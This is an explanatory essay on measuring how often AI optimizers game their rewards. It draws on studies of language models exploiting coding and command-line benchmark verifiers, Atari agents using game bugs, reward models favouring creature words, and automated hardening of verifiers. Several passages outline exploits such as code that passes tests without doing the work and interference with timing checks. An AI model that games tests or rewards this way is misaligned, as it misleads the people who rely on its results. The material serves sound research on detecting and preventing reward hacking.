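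The starting probability therefore helps predict gaming, but two studies differ on how much. Prime Intellect found that, above a starting share of about 1 percent, every doubling saved 3 to 5 steps. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach the 50 percent threshold. Their evidence is stronger, with 325 runs and over 19 million episodes on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, whereas Prime Intellect gives one result per word. The findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed the word and kept the training recipe fixed, while Deng and colleagues also compared different recipes, which can matter more than the starting rate.

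The order of the training problems alone had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to pick four orderings that they expected to delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. A developer whose training budget ended between the two onsets could report mostly gamed runs or mostly clean ones depending on the order, even with the same model, problems and loophole.

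Chance also affects when gaming begins. The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times with different random seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. Many researchers have the budget for only one run per condition, which provides little evidence of how often a recipe leads to gaming.

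### Runs in which gaming did not take hold

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce gaming. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints in the problem descriptions, so that a model could in principle work out each exploit. It then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried single and multiple attempts per problem and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

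In the one run that EleutherAI shows in detail, its measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. The measure was the difference between the scores from an exploitable checker and a secure one. Even this slow rise overstates the gaming, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker missed.

The group suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer a hack from one problem to another. In a separate test, it fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of 13 exploits and then tried them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, both models found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. If Qwen behaves the same way in reinforcement learning, it would have to discover each exploit almost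 separately, so a single discovery would have little effect on the run as a whole.

EleutherAI doesn't give the number of runs, so these results can't be used to calculate a rate. With a 50 percent threshold, the numerator is probably zero, since the group never got high rates of hacking from any run it could afford. With a 2 percent threshold, it could be larger. The number of runs matters even if the numerator is zero, because zero gamed runs out of 10 would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 26 percent, while zero out of 100 would lower that limit to 3 percent.

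In another project, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of an exploit while it was still too rare to observe easily. If that probability were much smaller than one over the number of episodes in a planned run, a developer could use the discovery formula to conclude that the run was unlikely to produce a reward hacker.

The researchers used importance sampling. They gave GPT-OSS 20B the opening words of reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit and let it continue, which makes exploits far more frequent. To correct for the higher frequency, they multiplied each success by the probability that the model would write those opening words itself, divided by their probability under the process that supplied them.

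At the first checkpoint, the method gave a probability of 3 in a billion. Direct sampling, with 64 attempts per problem, gave about 2.9 in 10,000, roughly 100,000 times higher. For a run of 100,000 episodes, the method's estimate implies a 0.03 percent chance of discovery, while the direct estimate implies near certainty. The direct estimate rests on only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but even the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval for that count implies about a 91 percent chance of discovery in such a run.

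The method failed because its opening words all pointed towards cheating, while most of the early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned it. At the third checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning. By the fifth checkpoint, this had fallen to 16.7 percent of 192. So the exploits looked accidental at first and started to look deliberate only later.

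The *trend* in the estimates did better, perfectly separating the 6 cases in which an exploit later passed the 10 percent threshold from the 10 in which it didn't. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because most of the 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits. The group also used written examples to train models on exploits, not reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the trend would predict which reinforcement learning runs end up gamed.

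Not seeing an exploit is also weak evidence. Four of the exploit types, covering 62 problems, didn't appear at the first three checkpoints. With 64 attempts per problem, that is zero cases in 3,968 attempts at each checkpoint, which is compatible with a probability of up to about 0.08 percent. At that probability, 100,000 episodes would contain 76 exploits on average.

### One exploit in three runs of Q*bert

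In an older example, *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each iteration, the algorithm made 798 copies of the current network with random changes to its weights and played one episode with each copy. It then built the next network from a weighted average of the changes in the 50 best copies. The researchers did three training runs per game.

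In Q*bert, a game about jumping between platforms, one of the evolved networks found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game stayed on the first level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points. The researchers didn't know why. They also describe another trick, in which the agent jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy to its death, earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated the cycle without trying to finish the level.

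The bug evidently turned up in one of the three main Q*bert runs. The runs' average final scores were about 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000. When the researchers played 30 episodes with the network that had found the bug, 22 episodes gave low scores. Eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones average roughly 263,000, which matches the best run. The final network therefore used the bug in about 27 percent of episodes, so the run counts as gamed under a threshold of 2 or 10 percent but not under one of 50 percent.

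Counting only the bug, the rate per run is 1 in 3 for Q*bert and 1 in 24 across all eight games. Counting the luring trick too could double both figures. The researchers also ran a second evolution strategy three times per game, and its Q*bert scores never exceeded 13,000, so including those runs lowers the bug's rate across all eight games to 1 in 48. The rate also depends on the length of the runs. After the equivalent of one hour of training, the best Q*bert network averaged 8,000 points, and the enormous scores appeared only in the five-hour results, so a study that stopped after an hour would have found no case of the bug.

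Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't give the total number of episodes, but they say the time limit allowed up to thousands of iterations. 1,000 iterations would be 798,000 episodes. The discovery formula can't give a reliable probability for the bug from this figure, because the network had to learn to complete the first level before it could reach the bug, so p was probably close to zero at the start of training.

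A discovery also has a limited effect in this algorithm because only the ranking of the copies matters. A copy that scores a million points has no more influence than one that wins by a single point. With 50 parents, the best copy gets about 8 percent of the weight in the average, so if no other copy in that iteration used the bug, the next network could easily lose the exploit.

### One enormous run or hundreds of small ones

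A run in that study covered one game, but a single reinforcement learning run on a frontier language model may cover thousands of environments. A threshold on the share of all episodes can then hide a lot of gaming. If a run divides its episodes equally among 1,000 environments and the model games every episode in 15 of them, the overall share is 1.5 percent, so the run doesn't count as gamed under the 2 percent rule.

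*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a smaller case of the same problem. During one early training run on a mixture of tasks, models recovered the code they were supposed to write from copies left in the environment. They did this in 12.33 percent of all attempts at a set of tasks called CodeWorld, and in 42.84 percent of those that earned a positive reward. If CodeWorld had supplied a tenth of the episodes and models had not gamed any other tasks, the rate across all episodes in the run would have been about 1.2 percent.

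In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a much larger run, saying that successful reward hacking stayed "very low" across all training environments during part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. Because OpenAI gave no number or threshold, nobody outside the company can tell whether this counts as a gamed run. Even a run without gaming could still produce a model that games its tasks, as METR's RE-Bench results for an early version of o3 show.

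A rate per training run is also imprecise when there are few runs. An evolutionary study with 200 small runs can report a rate of 3 percent, or 3.5 percent if one more run is gamed, but a company that trains one frontier model can report only 0 or 100 percent. If that single run is gamed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is 2.5 to 100 percent.

The rate per training run depends on how a given amount of training is divided into runs. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered in each episode, and every discovery leads to a gamed run. A laboratory that divides 100 million episodes into 1,000 runs of 100,000 would expect about 95 gamed runs, a rate of 9.5 percent. A laboratory that spends all 100 million on one run would almost certainly find the exploit and report a rate of 100 percent.

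## What does a rate per environment or per reward specification measure?

A rate per environment counts each task once, however many runs or episodes it took to find the gaming. In the boat-racing example, the rate was 5 percent because agents gamed one of the 20 games. A rate per reward specification likewise counts each scoring rule once.

The numerator of either fraction could count what is gameable or what has been gamed. An environment is gameable if it contains an exploit, and gamed if somebody has observed an optimizer using one. CoastRunners is both. No agent gamed the other 19 games, but some may well contain exploits no agent found.

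Researchers can't usually observe that an environment has no exploit. They can only search for one, so what they report is the share *found* gameable. Suppose they make m attempts at each of J environments, and each attempt at environment j has a probability $q_j$ of turning up an exploit. If the attempts are independent, the expected share found gameable is

$$S(m) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[1-(1-q_j)^m\right].$$

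Another attempt can't lower any term in this sum, so the share can only rise with search effort. By contrast, more attempts make a rate per episode more precise without pushing it upwards.

### A search through 1,860 tasks

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, searched five public benchmarks in which a language model works at a computer's command line. Each task comes with a verifier, a set of automated tests that decides whether the model succeeded. The researchers added an instruction to every task telling the model to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. Over 40,000 trials produced at least one apparent hack on 395 of the 1,860 tasks. They then searched those 395 tasks more thoroughly, checked some of the results by hand and confirmed hacks in 331. Most of the confirmed hacks involved code that passes the tests but does no real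 work.

The rate per environment is therefore 331 out of 1,860, or 17.8 percent. The benchmarks list 1,968 tasks between them, but one pair of benchmarks shares 88 tasks and another pair shares 20. Including the duplicates in both the numerator and the denominator barely changes the rate, giving 348 out of 1,968, or 17.7 percent. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports 323 gameable tasks out of 1,968, or 16 percent, which is too low because only the denominator includes duplicates. Dividing by 1,860 would give 17.4 percent.

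The pooled rate also mostly reflects one benchmark, SETA, which supplied 1,376 of the tasks. The rates for the five benchmarks range from 12.9 to 24 percent.

*Terminal Wrench* also contains a much higher figure, with 3,632 of the 6,289 attempts in the second stage (58 percent) confirmed as hacks. These attempts cover only the 331 tasks already known to be gameable, at about 19 attempts per task. If the other 1,529 tasks had each received 19 attempts and none had succeeded, the rate per attempt would have been about 10 percent. Since the researchers told the models to look for exploits, neither percentage estimates how often a model games a task when simply asked to do it.

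The models didn't always follow that instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 percent of its attempts, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A search using only Claude could make the same benchmarks look safer, because in many attempts Claude solved the task instead of looking for a way to game it.

A failed search is also weak evidence that a task has no exploit. The first stage averaged about 21 trials per task. If none of 21 independent trials found an exploit, one could still turn up in as many as 13 percent of trials, at 95 percent confidence.

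More search also produces more false positives. If a judge wrongly labels 1 percent of attempts as hacks, 20 attempts at an environment with no exploit have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one false case. The second stage can remove these cases, which is why the count could fall from 395 to 331 while the search continued. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those 49 are typical, fewer than about 6 percent of the confirmed environments are false positives.

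### The same 77 tasks, searched harder

Zhong and colleagues then tested 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, one of the benchmark families in the original search. Their results show how high the share of tasks found gameable can rise.

| Search | Tasks with a confirmed exploit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original audit, with three models | 28 of 77 | 36 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three attempts per task | 36 of 77 | 47 percent |
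| Gemini 3.1 Pro, results of three such rounds pooled | 51 of 77 | 66 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight known exploits to try, three rounds pooled | 77 of 77 | 100 percent |

The increase from 47 to 66 percent comes only from more attempts of the same kind. Over those attempts, the rate per attempt rose only from 31.5 to 35.7 percent. The audit in the top row used different prompts and a different judging procedure, so its lower figure isn't an earlier point on the same curve. These 77 tasks aren't typical of Terminal Bench, since the audit found exploits in only about 16 percent of the benchmark's original tasks.

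The researchers also asked Gemini to solve the 77 tasks normally, again with three attempts per task. The judge flagged only five passing solutions as illegitimate. The researchers checked them and found that one was a mistake by the judge and the other four were borderline. So the model gamed at most four of the 77 tasks, or 5 percent, without being asked to, compared with 47 percent when it was asked. The judge may have missed some cases, but it would have had to miss many to explain the difference.

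Planted exploits also show that the share of environments a model can game differs from the share of trajectories in which it does. Roth and colleagues designed all their environments to be gameable, yet o3 used an exploit in only about 16 percent of its trajectories.

### Gameable in principle

Mathematics might seem to offer a way round the search. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the optimizer receives. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total proxy reward that a policy π earns, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

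$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \text{ and } J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair is unhackable. Any plan that earns more from the proxy is at least as good for the owner, because each extra proxy point is also worth 1 point to the owner, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more from the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

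The proxy that was safe before becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, and earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, and earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.9 true points. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

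Skalse and colleagues prove that any two non-trivial reward functions are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they are equivalent. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action.

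The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If we picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, some small step goes up along one and down along the other. The set of all stochastic policies has no gaps, so it contains two policies separated by such a step. The conflict disappears only if the two directions are the same, in which case the rewards rank every policy identically.

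A "gameable in principle" rate is therefore uninformative. Hardly any designer writes a reward that ranks every conceivable policy exactly as they would, so the rate is close to 100 percent for any collection of specifications. It would not distinguish CoastRunners from the 19 games in which nothing went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" for this reason and proposes one based on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

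Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no agent is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

Restricting the policies changes the result only if the restriction is severe. Keeping only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't change it, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem's condition to require that the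 policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial proxy either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

But the theorem for finite sets guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer could easily miss it. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 different orderings of the four policies without ties. Two orderings without ties are unhackable only if they are identical, so for any true ordering, 11 of the 12 proxy orderings are hackable. The rate can be below 100 percent here, but it depends on which policies the researcher allows and how the proxies are chosen.

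Experiments can measure how often specifications are gamed in practice rather than in principle, though they need a fair sample of specifications. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues optimized proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. That is a rate of 56 percent per setting, but the researchers had built the proxies by hand to study reward hacking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a graded measure of how closely the preferences induced by a reward function match those of a human stakeholder.

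### Audits of hand-written rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked other researchers' published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely. For nine of the 10, they could calculate the total reward for an imaginary car that drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination, and for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward than the car that stayed parked.

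A harder test looks at how much risk a reward function tolerates. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway loses 10 and staying parked earns nothing. Then p is 1 in 11, or one successful trip for every ten crashes. Those eleven trips cover 60 kilometres, which is an average of one crash every 6 kilometres. This reward function passes the first test, but a car that crashed every 7 kilometres would still score better than one that stayed parked.

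Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have approved a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These audits found high rates per reward specification, 78 percent for the first test and 100 percent for the second. Of the full set of 19 publications, 13 (68 percent) rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, which usually go with good driving but aren't the goal. Yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the cars' learned behaviour. In their one example of a learned loophole, which is fairly mild, a racing agent kept to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, when a better line was available.

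The way researchers write reward functions probably explains much of this. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A team that saw its car driving in circles would have changed the reward before publishing. Published reward functions are therefore mostly the drafts that researchers kept, while catalogs of specification gaming collect the failures. The rate of gaming among published reward functions is weak evidence of how often a first draft goes wrong.

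*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) links this practice to two kinds of bad design, overfitting and invalid task specifications. The 2021 audit had already raised the worry about overfitting. A team may tune a reward until one algorithm behaves well after a short training run, then use it with another algorithm or for much longer. The specification is the same, but the evidence that it produces good behaviour comes from the algorithm and training length the team used for tuning.

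Later work on driving hasn't produced a larger count. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. One of those checks is whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, which the review considers impractical to check by hand for a task as complex as driving. The automated searches of command-line benchmarks don't rely on manual checking, but they audit test suites for language models, so their 17.8 percent isn't an update of the driving figures.

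### One flaw, many tasks

The number of environments differs from the number of reward specifications when several tasks share one but not the other. Suppose a laboratory evolves robots in a simulator with a bug that lets a body gain energy by hitting the ground. It uses 12 fitness functions, for tasks such as jumping, running and climbing, and evolution exploits the bug under 8 of them. If the simulator counts as one environment, the rate per environment is 1 out of 1. If each fitness function counts as a reward specification, the rate per reward specification is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, even though fixing the one bug would clear all eight cases.

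The reverse happens in KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast code for graphics processors. The 100 tasks that Zhong and colleagues studied all use the same verifier, which checks the output and times the code. Anyone who can interfere with the timer on one task can do so on all of them. This counts as 100 gameable environments out of 100, or one gameable specification out of one. The researchers therefore ran their main evaluation on a single task. A confidence interval that treated the 100 tasks as independent would be far too narrow.

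The 100 percent for Terminal Bench in the table above has a similar explanation. All eight supplied exploits tamper with software that the tests rely on, and many tasks use the same software. The lower figures come from searches without those hints, in which the models often found weaknesses in the tests for a particular task.

Sometimes a better specification can't help because the problem is in the environment. One Terminal Bench task asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. An ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result inside the sealed environment where the task runs, so no verifier there can distinguish the two.

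With a learned reward, the effects of one specification can spread even further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Rogero's overview classes this as reward hacking, and it fits the definition used here because the habit scored well and nobody at OpenAI intended it.

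The rate depends heavily on the unit. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. The reward favoured creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance from a reward with no preference. Per reward specification, the count is one, but OpenAI doesn't give the total number of reward signals.

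During training, creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training, and adds that training later models on text from earlier ones can spread such a habit further. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. A count per environment would include many conversations that the faulty reward never scored, while a count per specification would attribute all of them to one reward.

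### Does a repaired specification count again?

Designers often fix known exploits, and the rate then depends on whether the repaired version counts as a new unit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, which has 89 tasks, 28 of them revised after a community review. Bercovich and colleagues had found exploits in 14 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. If the revisions fixed all 14 and introduced no new exploits, 16 percent of the tasks would have been gameable at some point and none would be gameable now. Counting each revised task as a new specification would give 14 out of 117, or 12 percent.

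Automated repair makes the choice of unit more important. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zhong and colleagues built a loop in which a "hacker" model attacks the verifier, a "fixer" model patches it, and a "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes, after which the hacker attacks the new version. If a task goes through eight successful attacks and eight repairs before the hacker fails, counting versions gives eight gameable specifications out of nine, or 89 percent. A benchmark whose maintainers never looked for exploits would have a rate of zero. The paper avoids this distortion by treating each repaired version as a later state of the same environment.

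There is still a case for testing every version separately, because repairs don't always make a verifier safer. In the KernelBench experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time against the original verifier, 2 percent after round 2, 61 percent after round 5 and zero after round 8. On Terminal Bench, one variant of the loop, in which the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code, raised the success rate of the known exploits from 42.9 to 50.7 percent.

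Even the zero applies only to one kind of search. The hacker inside the KernelBench loop could read the verifier's code for much of the process, and it hadn't run out of new exploits after 14 rounds. The outside attackers couldn't read the code, and all their attacks had failed since round 8. The same verifier could therefore count as gameable in one study and not in another.

A verifier can also reach zero by rejecting everything. The final KernelBench verifier at first blocked every attack and every honest solution in the test set. The researchers had to relax two checks, after which it accepted 98 percent of honest solutions for Gemini and 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, the repairs lowered the pass rate for honest attempts from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. A falling rate of gameable specifications is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for honest solutions.

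Which version of a task to count depends on the question. To estimate how often designers write gameable specifications, a researcher should count each task's original version once. Someone deciding whether to use a benchmark today needs results from the latest version, tested again after the last repair. Neither should treat successive versions as independent evidence, since most of the code usually stays the same. Repair can also make different tasks less independent of each other. For example, the final verifier for the KernelBench task that Zhong and colleagues examined contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

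## Can a rate be stated per unit of optimization pressure?

Rates per training run and per environment rise with the amount of search, so a laboratory that trains longer will usually report more gaming, even if its reward specifications are no worse. One remedy is to divide the number of cases by optimization pressure, to compare laboratories at equal search. In the boat-racing example, circling first appeared in 6 runs over 2 million episodes, a rate of 3 per million episodes.

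A rate per unit of optimization pressure is useful only if researchers can measure search in a way that works for different optimizers. The chance of gaming must also stay roughly constant from one unit of search to the next, and neither condition holds well.

### Evaluations, training steps and compute

An evaluation is one scoring of one attempt. Researchers can count evaluations for genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best one, without any training. But the count doesn't reflect how the optimizer uses the scores, so a million random attempts count the same as a million attempts that each build on the last.

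Best-of-n sampling has no training steps, and in reinforcement learning and evolution, the researcher chooses how many evaluations go into each step or generation. Deng and colleagues used between 16 and 64 answers per problem in their coding runs, and found that more answers per problem can make hacking dominant at an earlier step. In an invented example, suppose each step covers 10 problems, and hacking becomes dominant at step 100 with 16 answers per problem and at step 60 with 64. Hacking then becomes dominant 40 percent sooner in steps with 64 answers, but much later in evaluations, after 38,400 answers instead of 16,000.

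Compute, such as hours on a graphics processor, can be measured for every optimizer, but it measures resources used, not optimization pressure. Deng and colleagues spent about 9,000 processor hours on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The larger model needs several times as much computation per answer, so switching to it would lower the rate per hour even if it gamed the same share of answers. A faster simulator would raise the rate per hour because more attempts would fit into each hour.

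### Bits of selection and selection intensity

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer by how unlikely its result would be by chance. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the probability that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one achieved, and take a logarithm:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{a random outcome is at least as good})}.$$

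A result that one random attempt in a million would match represents about 20 bits of optimization. Picking the best of 16 random answers applies about 4 bits.

The formula needs a preference ordering and a definition of "random", and specification gaming complicates the choice of ordering. Circling in the lagoon scores many bits if we rank the boat's behaviour by game points, because it beats almost anything that random steering would produce, but it scores almost none if we rank by progress round the course. Measuring pressure towards the stated objective requires ranking by points.

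The definition of "random" matters even more for language models. Almost no random strings of characters are working programs, but half of a trained model's answers may be. The same program could therefore represent thousands of bits of optimization measured against random strings, but only one bit measured against the model's answers. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

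Commenters on the essay also objected that the formula doesn't include the number of trials. One compared a landscape with a single hill to an equally large one with many. Reaching the highest point counts as the same number of bits in both, but it is much harder in the second. A later comment distinguishes power, which an observer can read off the result, from effort (also called optimization pressure), which depends on how the optimizer searches. Bits of selection measure power in this sense, so they don't measure how much searching it took to find an exploit.

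Evolutionary computation has its own measure, selection intensity, which is how far the parents' average score lies above the population's average, in standard deviations:

$$I = \frac{\bar{f}_{\text{parents}} - \bar{f}_{\text{population}}}{\sigma}.$$

If scores follow a bell curve and the algorithm breeds from the top 20 of 100 candidates, I is about 1.4 in every generation. An exploit can badly distort this measure. Suppose 99 candidates score about zero and one finds a bug worth a million points. The algorithm still breeds from its top 20, but I falls to 0.4 because the one enormous score inflates the standard deviation. The measure would show pressure dropping in the generation when gaming began.

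### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

Most work on language models measures pressure by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same outputs. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimized policy π,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the optimized policy produces more of the outputs that were rare under the starting policy. Raising an exploit's share of the answers to a prompt from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 1.6 nats, and raising it from one in a million to 50 percent takes at least 6.2.

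Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula for this. Let u be the share of possible answers that score below the one selected. For a single random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers, the density of u is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$, and since log u averages −1/n for the winner, this gives

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

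For n = 16, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, so making n more than 60 times larger adds only about 4 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had long treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the model is unlikely to write the same one twice.

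Long answers usually meet that condition, but many coding rewards raise a similar problem because they only distinguish passing from failing. If half of a model's programs pass the tests and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass, the divergence again can't exceed 0.69 nats, even if all the programs differ. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, more than twice the true figure.

The table shows how far each measure applies to three kinds of optimizer.

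| Measure | Evolutionary algorithm | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Candidates scored | Episodes | n per prompt |
| Training steps | Generations | Policy updates | None |
| Compute | Available | Available | Available |
| Bits of selection | Needs a definition of a random candidate | Needs a definition of a random policy or outcome | About $\log_2 n$ |
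| Selection intensity | Available in each generation | No parents to compare | Available, with the winner as the only parent |
| KL divergence | Often infinite or undefined | Available if policies give action probabilities | At most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ |

The infinite values arise because an evolved controller is often deterministic. If it always applies one exact force to a joint, and the starting policy gave that force a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. A researcher could instead compare the distributions of controllers in the first and last populations, but that measures changes in the candidates' genes, and those changes may not affect what the robots do.

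### How the true score changes with KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made KL the usual horizontal axis for this kind of research. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against one of these proxies, and checked what happened to the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the results fitted two curves:

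$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. α describes roughly how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

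The two curves have quite different shapes. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for both methods, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats and reinforcement learning at about 400. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and without a KL penalty the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

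For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different algorithms optimize. A change unrelated to the reward, such as a new preference between two equally good phrasings, adds KL without any optimization, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add very little KL. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first and later reached a higher gold peak.

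The gold curve isn't a gaming rate either. Suppose optimization improves 90 percent of answers by 1 point each and turns the other 10 percent into exploits that are 3 points worse. The average still rises by 0.6 points, so a researcher who waits for the curve to fall will miss the exploits.

Later work supports the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. But how much KL is too much depends on the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain depends on the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the gain grew roughly as

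$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

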